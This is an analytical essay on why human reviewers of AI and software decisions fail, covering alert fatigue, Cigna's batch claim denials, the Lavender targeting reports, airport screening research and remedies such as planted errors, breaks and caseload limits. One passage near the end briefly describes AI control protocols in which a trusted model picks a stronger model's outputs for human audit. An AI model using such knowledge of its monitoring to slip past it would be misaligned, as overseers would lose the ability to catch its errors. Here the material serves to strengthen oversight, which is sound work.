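Hospitals and clinics had a version of this problem long before AI review. Their software interrupts doctors with alerts about drug interactions or overdue tests, and doctors override most of them. Overriding an alert is the easiest response, so a high override rate may indicate neglect, whereas in the review of AI decisions a low rate may indicate it. People in the field blame "alert fatigue", a label that covers several causes.

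Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue, cognitive overload and desensitisation. Overloaded clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters, so busier clinicians should accept fewer alerts. Desensitised clinicians respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often, so acceptance should peak when an alert is new and then decline.

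The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Drug-alert acceptance had little room to fall further, so the reminders are more informative.

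| Difference | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | No detectable difference |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| A reminder's age since its introduction | No consistent decline |

Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as repeated if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. They concluded that alert fatigue came from complex work and a high share of uninformative alerts, and found no evidence that it came from workload itself or from desensitisation.

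The evidence against workload does little to rule out time pressure, because visits per year measure how much a clinician worked, not how hurried she was. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day for 30 days has 600 visits and one who sees ten a day for 200 days has 2,000, yet if their days are equally long, the first has half as much time for each patient. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information about time pressure. Time pressure may even explain their strongest result, since each extra reminder in a visit of fixed length leaves less time for the others.

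The study also counts repeated reminders as a source of overload, because they are probably uninformative and the clinician still has to clear them. But repetition also defines monotony, so the same 10% could support the opposite hypothesis. It may also reflect clinicians' good judgment. When they had dismissed the first reminder about a patient, they dismissed 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A doctor who knows that a patient refused a vaccine in March has a reason to dismiss the reminder in May.

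The direct test of desensitisation was small, with only six new reminders that ran for long enough and data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one reminder, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then declined, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had already stopped noticing pop-ups, a new one would start with a low acceptance rate that could not fall much further. Ancker and colleagues accept that such saturation may have hidden both effects.

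Other tests do show a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study from 2012, in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Vance and colleagues later found a decline in a test with app permissions, and Anthropic found one in a test with a dangerous command. But neither measured how busy the participants were, so neither tested the two causes against each other.

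In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed research on nurses' digital work and concluded that managers need separate measures of time burden, cognitive burden and alert burden. A nurse who has no time but gets few alerts could answer a general question about workload the same way as a nurse who has ample time but gets constant alerts.

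### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna is often cited as an example of human review without judgment. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna will pay for the treatment. Claims that don't match go to Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to be denied as medically unnecessary. According to internal documents and former employees, the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

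Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna later said only a small subset of services went through PxDx.

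An average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not by itself show that the doctors were under time pressure. At that speed, the reported 300,000 denials took 100 hours, spread over two months and several doctors. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked at the average speed, she spent about 40 hours on them, or an hour each working day. Had she done nothing else for eight hours a day, she could have given each claim about nine and a half seconds.

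So the director never had enough time to open every file, but she may also have had hours that she did not spend on these claims. According to the table, a reviewer under time pressure has no spare time. The public record does not describe the director's other duties, so it is unclear whether she had spare time. Cigna did send its directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared, which could have pushed them to work fast even without a formal quota.

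More time per case might not have helped much either. According to the former employees, the directors saw no patient records in this process, and the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. A doctor would have learned little more from such a claim in five minutes than in one second. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that requiring a manual review of each would mean hiring many more medical directors. On his account, the shortage of doctors' time explains why Cigna designed the process without an examination, not what went wrong when a particular doctor handled a claim. Monotony explains even less, because the job never included an examination that repetition could have made less careful.

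Which condition is present depends largely on what the review was for. If a director only has to confirm that two codes don't match, a second or two could be adequate and utilisation would be low. If she has to judge medical necessity, she needs the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been justified, based on information in his records that the codes would not have shown.

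Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and the court had to interpret health plans under which a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors used the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dated March 31, Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

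The ruling is easy to overstate, because at that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a legal claim, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found, from Cigna's unrebutted evidence, that PxDx had played no part in the denials for three of the six plaintiffs. He did not need to ask why the doctors were so quick, because a doctor who signs without reading has failed to make the decision, whether she was rushed, bored or following instructions.

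The case is still undecided. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That month the parties also reported, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. They proposed October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, and the trial is set for November 30, 2027.

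Those documents may contain what the public record lacks: how many hours the directors had for PxDx claims, what other work they had, whether they could take a claim out of a batch and look into it, and how often they did. The share of wrong denials is also unknown, and appeals are a poor measure of it because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

### Targets approved in 20 seconds

A second figure of this kind comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handling dozens a day. The check mainly established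 that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters were men.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who it said must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The officers and the army disagree on whether this examination took place at all, so any diagnosis holds only if the officers' account is accurate.

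Even on that version, spending 20 seconds on each target does not establish time pressure. Fifty targets at that rate take about 17 minutes, and an officer could have spent the rest of the day on other urgent work or waiting for the next batch. Officers also said commanders demanded more targets, which suggests hurry, but the reporting does not give the caseload and working hours needed to calculate utilisation.

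Errors were not rare either. The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred targets and found the system right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about five of every 50 approvals would be wrong. A laboratory observer would find it far easier to keep looking for something that common than for something that appears once in 500 cases.

The content of the check matters more than its length. Officers said that the system sometimes wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Confirming that such a person is male cannot reveal the mistake, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The reviewing officers also said that nobody required them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, the instructions would have made the review nominal even for a rested officer with one target a day.

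It remains unclear whether an officer could have examined the intelligence and refused a target without penalty. It is also unclear whether other analysts had already examined the same people, as the army's reply might imply. If they had, the 20 seconds would be a final confirmation, and the relevant review time would be the time those analysts spent.

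## Which remedy fits which condition

Airport screeners in the European Union look at X-ray images for twenty minutes and then do something else for at least ten. This schedule would not suit every tired reviewer, because at Desk C it would cut the time per claim from 24 seconds to 16.

ISO 10075-2, the part of ISO's mental workload standard that gives design advice, has changed how it sorts such remedies. The 1996 edition grouped its guidelines by type of impairment (fatigue, monotony, reduced vigilance and satiation), so an employer had to know what state a worker was in to find the right advice. It also warned designers not to treat workload as a single scale from too little to too much, and added that reducing workload too far can itself impair people.

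ISO arranged the 2024 edition by working condition instead, under headings such as "continuous time constraints", "sustained attention" and "identical task requirements". An annex relates the advice to the impairments. The new order is easier to use because an employer can see a working condition in the schedule. But underload has no heading of its own, and following the advice under one heading can still make another condition worse.

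### Planted errors

Airports have long planted fake threats in the work of their baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. This makes threats less rare, gives her feedback that real work rarely provides, and lets the airport count how many planted threats she finds (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*).

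Planting known targets can improve the detection of rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. In an ordinary block of 250 pictures, 10% contained a T. In another block, half of the students also saw 50 planted pictures, each with a T and followed by feedback, which raised the share with a T to 25%. These students found more of the ordinary Ts in that block, and their false alarms stayed near 2% or lower, so they were not just reporting a T more readily. The other students saw their extra pictures together, halfway through the block, and improved about as much.

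The benefit depends on what the planted errors look like. When students searched for both T and O, they gained most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the planted target and did not inspect more of the picture. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) raises the same problem for people who check research by AI systems. An employer can plant a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test, but the results show only how well reviewers catch errors of those kinds. At Desk B, planted wrong totals would not teach the reviewer to notice a receipt claimed twice.

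Planted errors may also make people readier to object without making them better judges. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested them against double reading, using simple artificial images. In double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image, which left time for planted targets that raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led people to find more real ones but also to raise more false alarms, and the evidence that people got better at telling targets from non-targets was weak. With only seven pairs of searchers per experiment, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a reviewer who objects more readily may be worth having anyway.

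Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who looks for such flaws could score well on planted images and still miss a real gun.

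Scores on planted threats do have some value. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners with higher scores were also better at finding real prohibited items that testers carried through the checkpoint, though scores were lower on these tests. About 100 planted threats per screener were enough to separate stronger from weaker groups when the threats were fairly hard to find. Decisions about an individual screener needed 214 on average, or 481 by a stricter standard.

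Falsely telling people that they missed targets also makes them more willing to object, according to research that Caruso and colleagues describe. Reviewers who discovered the trick would have little reason to trust their feedback again.

At Desk B, planting wrong receipts at the airport's rate of 2.9% would add about 14 a shift to the one real error. The reviewer would need ten minutes to check them, and the employer would have 100 results after seven or eight shifts. Reaching the 25% in Becker and colleagues' experiment would take about 159 planted receipts and two hours of checking, which is all the reviewer's spare time.

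At Desk A, four planted proposals a night would fill one of the five idle hours and give 100 results in 25 nights. The bank would have to invent the customers so that a miss doesn't freeze a real person's account. At Desk C, planting claims at the airport's rate would add 35 claims and 70 minutes of checking a day, when the reviewer is already 32 hours short each day. The results would show that she misses errors, but she would have even less time to find them.

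### Rest breaks and changes of task

Rest most clearly helps people whose task is to watch for something. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, and *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* found that even one-minute breaks restored performance in a dull watching task. It suggested that very short breaks reduce mind-wandering by briefly raising motivation. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* (2026) treats the best way to structure breaks as an open question.

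The evidence is weaker for people who inspect one item after another. Under the EU rule quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". The limit seems to come from research on watching, not on screening baggage. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, one group of screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and another worked for an hour without stopping. Performance did not fall in either group, although the breaks reduced distress.

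The same institute then tested longer sessions at a working airport over four months. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes while 19 others kept to about 20. The long sessions averaged 35 minutes, partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired. The two groups found nearly the same share of planted threats (85.5% and 85.7%).

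Detection fell during the longer sessions when images came quickly, because screeners sped up. An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues describe found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers' performance held steady for longer, over the first 200 women's mammograms after a break.

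Breaks should therefore help a watcher whose silence counts as approval. At Desk B they would probably make the day more bearable without improving detection much, although a one-hour experiment is weak evidence about the seventh hour. People doing fast work seem to need breaks most, but an airport screener has a colleague to take over the images, and the reviewer at Desk C has nobody to take over her claims. Breaks would leave her 16 seconds per claim, which lowers her accuracy in the tally model from 81% to about 77%. If a file takes 20 seconds to open, she could not read any of it.

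The EU rule lets a screener either rest or work at another position, so the airport studies can't separate the effect of rest from that of a change of task. ISO holds that monotony and reduced vigilance lift when the work changes, which favours rotation. Rotation works only if the new task is different enough, and switching from receipts to invoices would be too small a change.

Rotation can also spread work more evenly. If one company ran all three desks, it would have 49 hours of checking a day and 24 hours of reviewers' time. Rotating the three reviewers among the desks would leave them all short of time. Seven reviewers who rotated through all the work would each have a utilisation of 0.875 and a varied day, provided the company trained them all to investigate fraud.

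### A more active role

A reviewer who has to produce something cannot close a case automatically. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item most like the target in every picture, instead of answering "present" or "absent". The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people now picked something every time, which at Desk B would mean querying all 480 receipts. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed more of the rare ones. The more active task made people look, but they were still reluctant to report a target.

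At Desk B, the employer could hide the software's total and have the reviewer type in the total from the receipt. The software would then flag any difference. She would no longer have to approve or reject the software's total, so her reluctance to object would no longer matter. If typing added five seconds per receipt, her utilisation would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. ISO's 1996 edition advises designers to show an item next to its reference, because comparing is easier than remembering a standard. Showing both totals would make the check quicker, but it would also show her the expected answer.

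At Desk A, the bank could have the night reviewer investigate some accounts that the AI did not flag. She would have more to do, and the bank would learn about frauds the AI misses. Both ideas need testing. At Desk C, any extra step that lengthens the check takes time from other claims.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Many critics of automation bias recommend cognitive forcing, in which reviewers form their own view first. In the medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, it reduced overreliance under time pressure, but each case took about a third longer. If checks at Desk C also took about a third longer, utilisation would rise from 5.0 to about 6.7.

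*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

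Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so every correct answer was a disagreement with it, and neither group simply copied it. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. Physicians who judged first may have chosen a wrong answer and then seen the AI give the same one, but this is a guess. If the groups were of equal size, each had only 24 people, and the gap may be partly due to chance.

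Neely points out that the trial covered one diagnostic skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. By the end every recommendation was wrong, so the trial tested frequent errors rather than rare ones. Neely mentions no time limit or long run of identical cases, so the trial can't show whether judging first helps against monotony or time pressure. It does show that judging first is little use to a reviewer who can't judge reliably.

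Having the reviewer judge each case before seeing the AI's answer should help most at a desk like B, where she can easily recognise the error and mainly fails to look. Even there, she may start typing the answer she expects the AI to give. In underload, judging first would stop her from approving a proposal in ten seconds to get back to her film, but she could still enter a careless answer of her own.

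### Fewer or more varied prompts

Fewer prompts make review less repetitive, and dangerous requests become a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 100 times and one request is dangerous. If software approves 90 harmless requests by itself, the developer sees ten, including the dangerous one, and has ten times as long for each. The gain disappears if the software also approves the dangerous request, because then nobody sees it. At a desk like A, fewer prompts would only lengthen the wait between them.

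The field experiment with app permissions found that varying the prompts slows habituation. But ISO's 1996 edition advises designers to match displays to users' expectations, because a mismatch demands extra effort. If the two totals at Desk B appeared in a new place on each screen and took five seconds to find, the reviewer would spend 40 minutes a shift searching for them. At Desk C, the same five seconds would come out of the 24 available. Mixing different kinds of cases would provide variety while keeping the layout familiar.

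### Self-pacing

Reviewers differ so much that a single timetable suits few of them. In the airport field study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as all the other measured factors together, including time on task and workload. Screeners said that the best session length was 32 minutes on average, and that continuing became difficult after about 39. In another experiment that Buser and colleagues describe, novices screening for an hour performed equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

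Letting people choose their own breaks therefore seems to do no harm over an hour, at least for screening. But the airport screeners also worked faster as the session went on, perhaps without deciding to. A reviewer at Desk B who sets her own pace may also speed up, and finishing early would reward her for it.

At Desk C, removing a countdown lets the reviewer move time from easy claims to hard ones, but she still has an average of 24 seconds per claim. Self-pacing cannot help at Desk A, where the software determines when cases arrive.

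### Caseload, time per case and staff

A caseload ceiling directly addresses time pressure. At Desk C, five reviewers would have just enough time to check every claim, with none left for breaks or objections, while six would be busy 83% of the time. Hiring a second reviewer at Desk B would halve the run of identical checks but leave each reviewer with five idle hours. Hiring a second reviewer at Desk A would leave both with almost nothing to do.

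Employers can also shorten the check by choosing who does it. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the newspaper Bergens Tidende, where an AI writes short versions of finished stories and the reporter who wrote the story checks them. One of the paper's editors estimates that the check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing the short version takes three to five minutes. The newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre, but his explanation, that the reporter already knows what the right answer looks like, is still sensible. At the insurer nobody has worked through the claim before the software does, but a welfare office could send a recommendation to the caseworker who interviewed the applicant.

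A minimum time per case is a weaker remedy. Chen and Howe report that making people search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult search. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect persisted when they delayed the answer or showed the picture in two halves. A bored reviewer at Desk B would wait for the button to work without examining the case more closely.

At Desk C, a two-minute minimum would leave 960 claims in the queue every evening. Customers would suffer, but the staff shortage that 24-second approvals had hidden would be obvious, and the company would have to hire more people or stop promising to review every claim.

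Extra staff can also check the same cases twice, but this doubles the time each case needs, and the experiments disagree on whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect. When one searcher misses a rare target, the other often misses it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a more promising arrangement, in which different people looked for different kinds of target and missed fewer. An insurer could have one reviewer check the dates on every claim and another check the amounts, though both jobs would be more monotonous.

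### Bonuses and penalties

Rewards can make people look harder for rare things. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. A bonus for each correct final decision becomes very expensive when the AI is nearly always right, because reviewers earn it on almost every case. An employer can instead plant errors and pay for each one caught. At two euros per catch, the 14 planted receipts at Desk B would cost at most 28 euros a shift.

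A bonus for catches alone also rewards a reviewer who objects to everything, so the employer must also count false alarms. The airport's system did not record false alarms for each screener. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which is unfair when the sample is small. A screener who finds 80% of planted threats in the long run has about a 9% chance of scoring below 75% on any 100 of them.

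Bonuses should help most under underload, where the reviewer has time to check claims but would rather watch her film. They could also persuade a satiated reviewer at Desk B to keep comparing totals, but would do less for one who believes she is already looking. At Desk C, a bonus cannot give the reviewer the 32 hours she lacks. A penalty for each missed error would push her to object more often on thin evidence, and pay per claim cleared would push her to approve claims without reading them.

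### The remedies compared

Most entries in the first two columns come from research on visual search and airport screening, and nobody has confirmed them with people who check an AI all day. The entries for time pressure are more secure because they depend mainly on arithmetic.

| Remedy | Underload | Monotony | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Help, if they fill idle time | Help with errors of the planted kind | Harm, by adding cases |
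| Rest breaks | Help a watcher | Ease distress, with no gain in detection over an hour | Harm, unless a colleague takes over |
| Change of task | Helps, if it adds work | Helps, if the new work differs | Does nothing |
| More active role | Untested | Untested | Harms, if checks take longer |
| Fewer prompts | Harm | Help | Help |
| More varied prompts | Untested | Help | Harm, if slower to read |
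| Self-pacing | Does nothing | Matches fixed breaks over an hour | Helps a little |
| Lower caseload or more staff | Harm | Help a little, by shortening the run | Help |
| Minimum time per case | Does nothing | Does nothing | Harms, unless the caseload falls |
| Judging first | Untested | Untested | Fewer bad approvals, but slower checks |
| Bonuses for catches | Untested | Untested | Do nothing |

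### Curing one condition and creating another

Hiring five more people is expensive, so the insurer at Desk C will probably consider a filter first. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, already has one, a second AI model that checks the first model's suggested headlines and search terms before a journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six suggestions across the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner.

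Suppose a second model at Desk C clears most claims and sends only 120 of the 1,200 to the reviewer. Reviewing them takes her four hours, and utilisation falls from 5.0 to 0.5. Whether this improves review depends on which 120 she gets. If the model picks them at random, she sees a wrong claim about once every four shifts, half as often as when she read 240 random claims and signed the rest unread. If the 120 include 80% of the wrong claims, she sees about 1.9 a shift, and about one wrong claim every two shifts is cleared without her seeing it.

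Even in the better case, she now has four idle hours a day. As the filter improves, the company may let it handle more claims. If that left her 12 claims a shift, she would have 24 minutes of work, less than at Desk A. If the filter picks claims for one reason, such as a missing date, she would also do the same check over and over.

She also stops seeing the claims the filter clears, so she can't notice if it starts making mistakes. The company could check the filter by sending her a random sample of cleared claims. At 30 a shift, she would need to find no errors for 50 shifts to support the conclusion that no more than one in 500 cleared claims is wrong.

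AI safety research uses a similar arrangement in control protocols, where a weaker but trusted AI model selects which of a more capable model's outputs people should audit, because their time is limited. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that developers who rely on human intervention should state how they will preserve people's ability to detect errors, including while the automated monitor is unavailable. At Desk C, a day without the filter would return utilisation to 5.0, and the reviewer would be out of practice.

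A remedy for monotony can create time pressure in the same way. At Desk B, the airport's schedule would leave 320 minutes of checking time for 360 minutes of checks, a utilisation of 1.125. The employer could introduce this schedule safely only by cutting the caseload from 480 receipts to 426.

### Where conditions combine

If the caseload at Desk B doubles, the reviewer faces both monotony and time pressure. Which should the employer treat first?

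Suppose that she checks properly when she really looks, but that repetition makes her look at only a share a of the receipts she has time for. With utilisation u, the share of all receipts that she examines is

a × min(1, 1/u).

If the reviewer looks at 60% of the receipts she reaches (a = 0.6) and utilisation u is 1.5, she examines 40% of all receipts. A second reviewer would bring utilisation back to 0.75, and the two would examine 60%. If the employer instead removed the monotony completely with the airport's breaks, the reviewer would look at every receipt she reached, but the breaks would reduce her checking time and raise utilisation to 2.25, so she would examine only 44%.

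Time pressure should usually be relieved first, because most remedies for monotony need time that the reviewer doesn't have. Breaks leave less time for reviewing, planted errors lengthen the queue, and a more active role lengthens each check. This matters even more at Desk C, where the reviewer would have time to check only a fifth of the claims even with perfect attention.

There is a reasonable argument against this order. A remedy that took no time, such as a better-designed screen, could raise the share at the doubled Desk B to 67%, more than a second reviewer would, and cost much less. Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who approves in two seconds when she could take 60. An employer should therefore try the remedies that take no time at once, and expect a second reviewer to help only if it also treats monotony.

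The rule also fails when underload and time pressure alternate. If all twelve proposals at Desk A arrive in the last hour of the night, permanent extra staff would be idle for the other seven hours. Moving the deadline, or borrowing reviewers from other work for that hour, handles the peak without adding idle time. If the manager forbids overrides, more time or attention won't change the result, so reviewers need the authority to override before any other remedy can help.

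### Remedies that a rule can prescribe

A 2026 commentary summarised in *Duke Health's Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists time, knowledge, authority and the practical ability to intervene as four conditions for effective oversight. A general duty to allow enough time, like a duty to pay attention, is of little use to an inspector, who needs a requirement that leaves a record.

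Break rules are easy to check. The airport researchers used screeners' login and logout times to measure session lengths, and found 16 sessions of more than 70 minutes, although the study's limit was 60. But an easily checked rule can still be poorly founded. Buser and colleagues concluded that airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes, because the 20-minute limit makes staffing harder and seems to protect detection only when images come fast.

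Software can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered her own, and an inspector can confirm that it does. But the inspector can't tell from the record whether the reviewer thought about her answer or typed whatever came to mind. Minimum review times have the same weakness, since a file can stay open while nobody reads it.

The United States limits the caseload of cytology screeners, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope. Regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. That leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories. Each laboratory must record the slides and the hours, and an inspector can check compliance with those two numbers.

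The regulations also guard against employers treating the maximum as a quota. They state that 100 is not a performance target, and they require a supervisor to set each screener's limit based on her performance and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that screeners have judged negative, which can reveal misses that don't show up in a slide count.

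A caseload limit treats only time pressure. The Boston cytologists in the prevalence experiment worked in a country with this rule, and they still missed a larger share of abnormal cells when these were rare. The limit suits cytology because slides are fairly alike, but a fixed number of AI recommendations would be too high for complicated claims and too low for receipts.

For AI review, a ceiling on utilisation would adapt to the work. The employer would time competent reviewers on a sample of cases, record caseloads and hours, and keep utilisation below 1, with a margin for breaks and objections. This could put a figure on Colorado's "time reasonably necessary". An inspector could quickly find that 1,200 claims of two minutes each don't fit into eight hours. Employers would have a reason to understate how long a check takes, so the inspector should also time some checks herself.

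Rules against underload and monotony are harder to write, because nobody has agreed on how little work or variety is too little. A regulator could instead test how many errors reviewers catch. At the airport with 728 screeners, testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. An inspector could likewise insert her own wrong cases into a queue without warning the employer. If she inserted 100 and reviewers caught about 80%, she would know the true rate to within about eight percentage points. Neely suggests going further and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.
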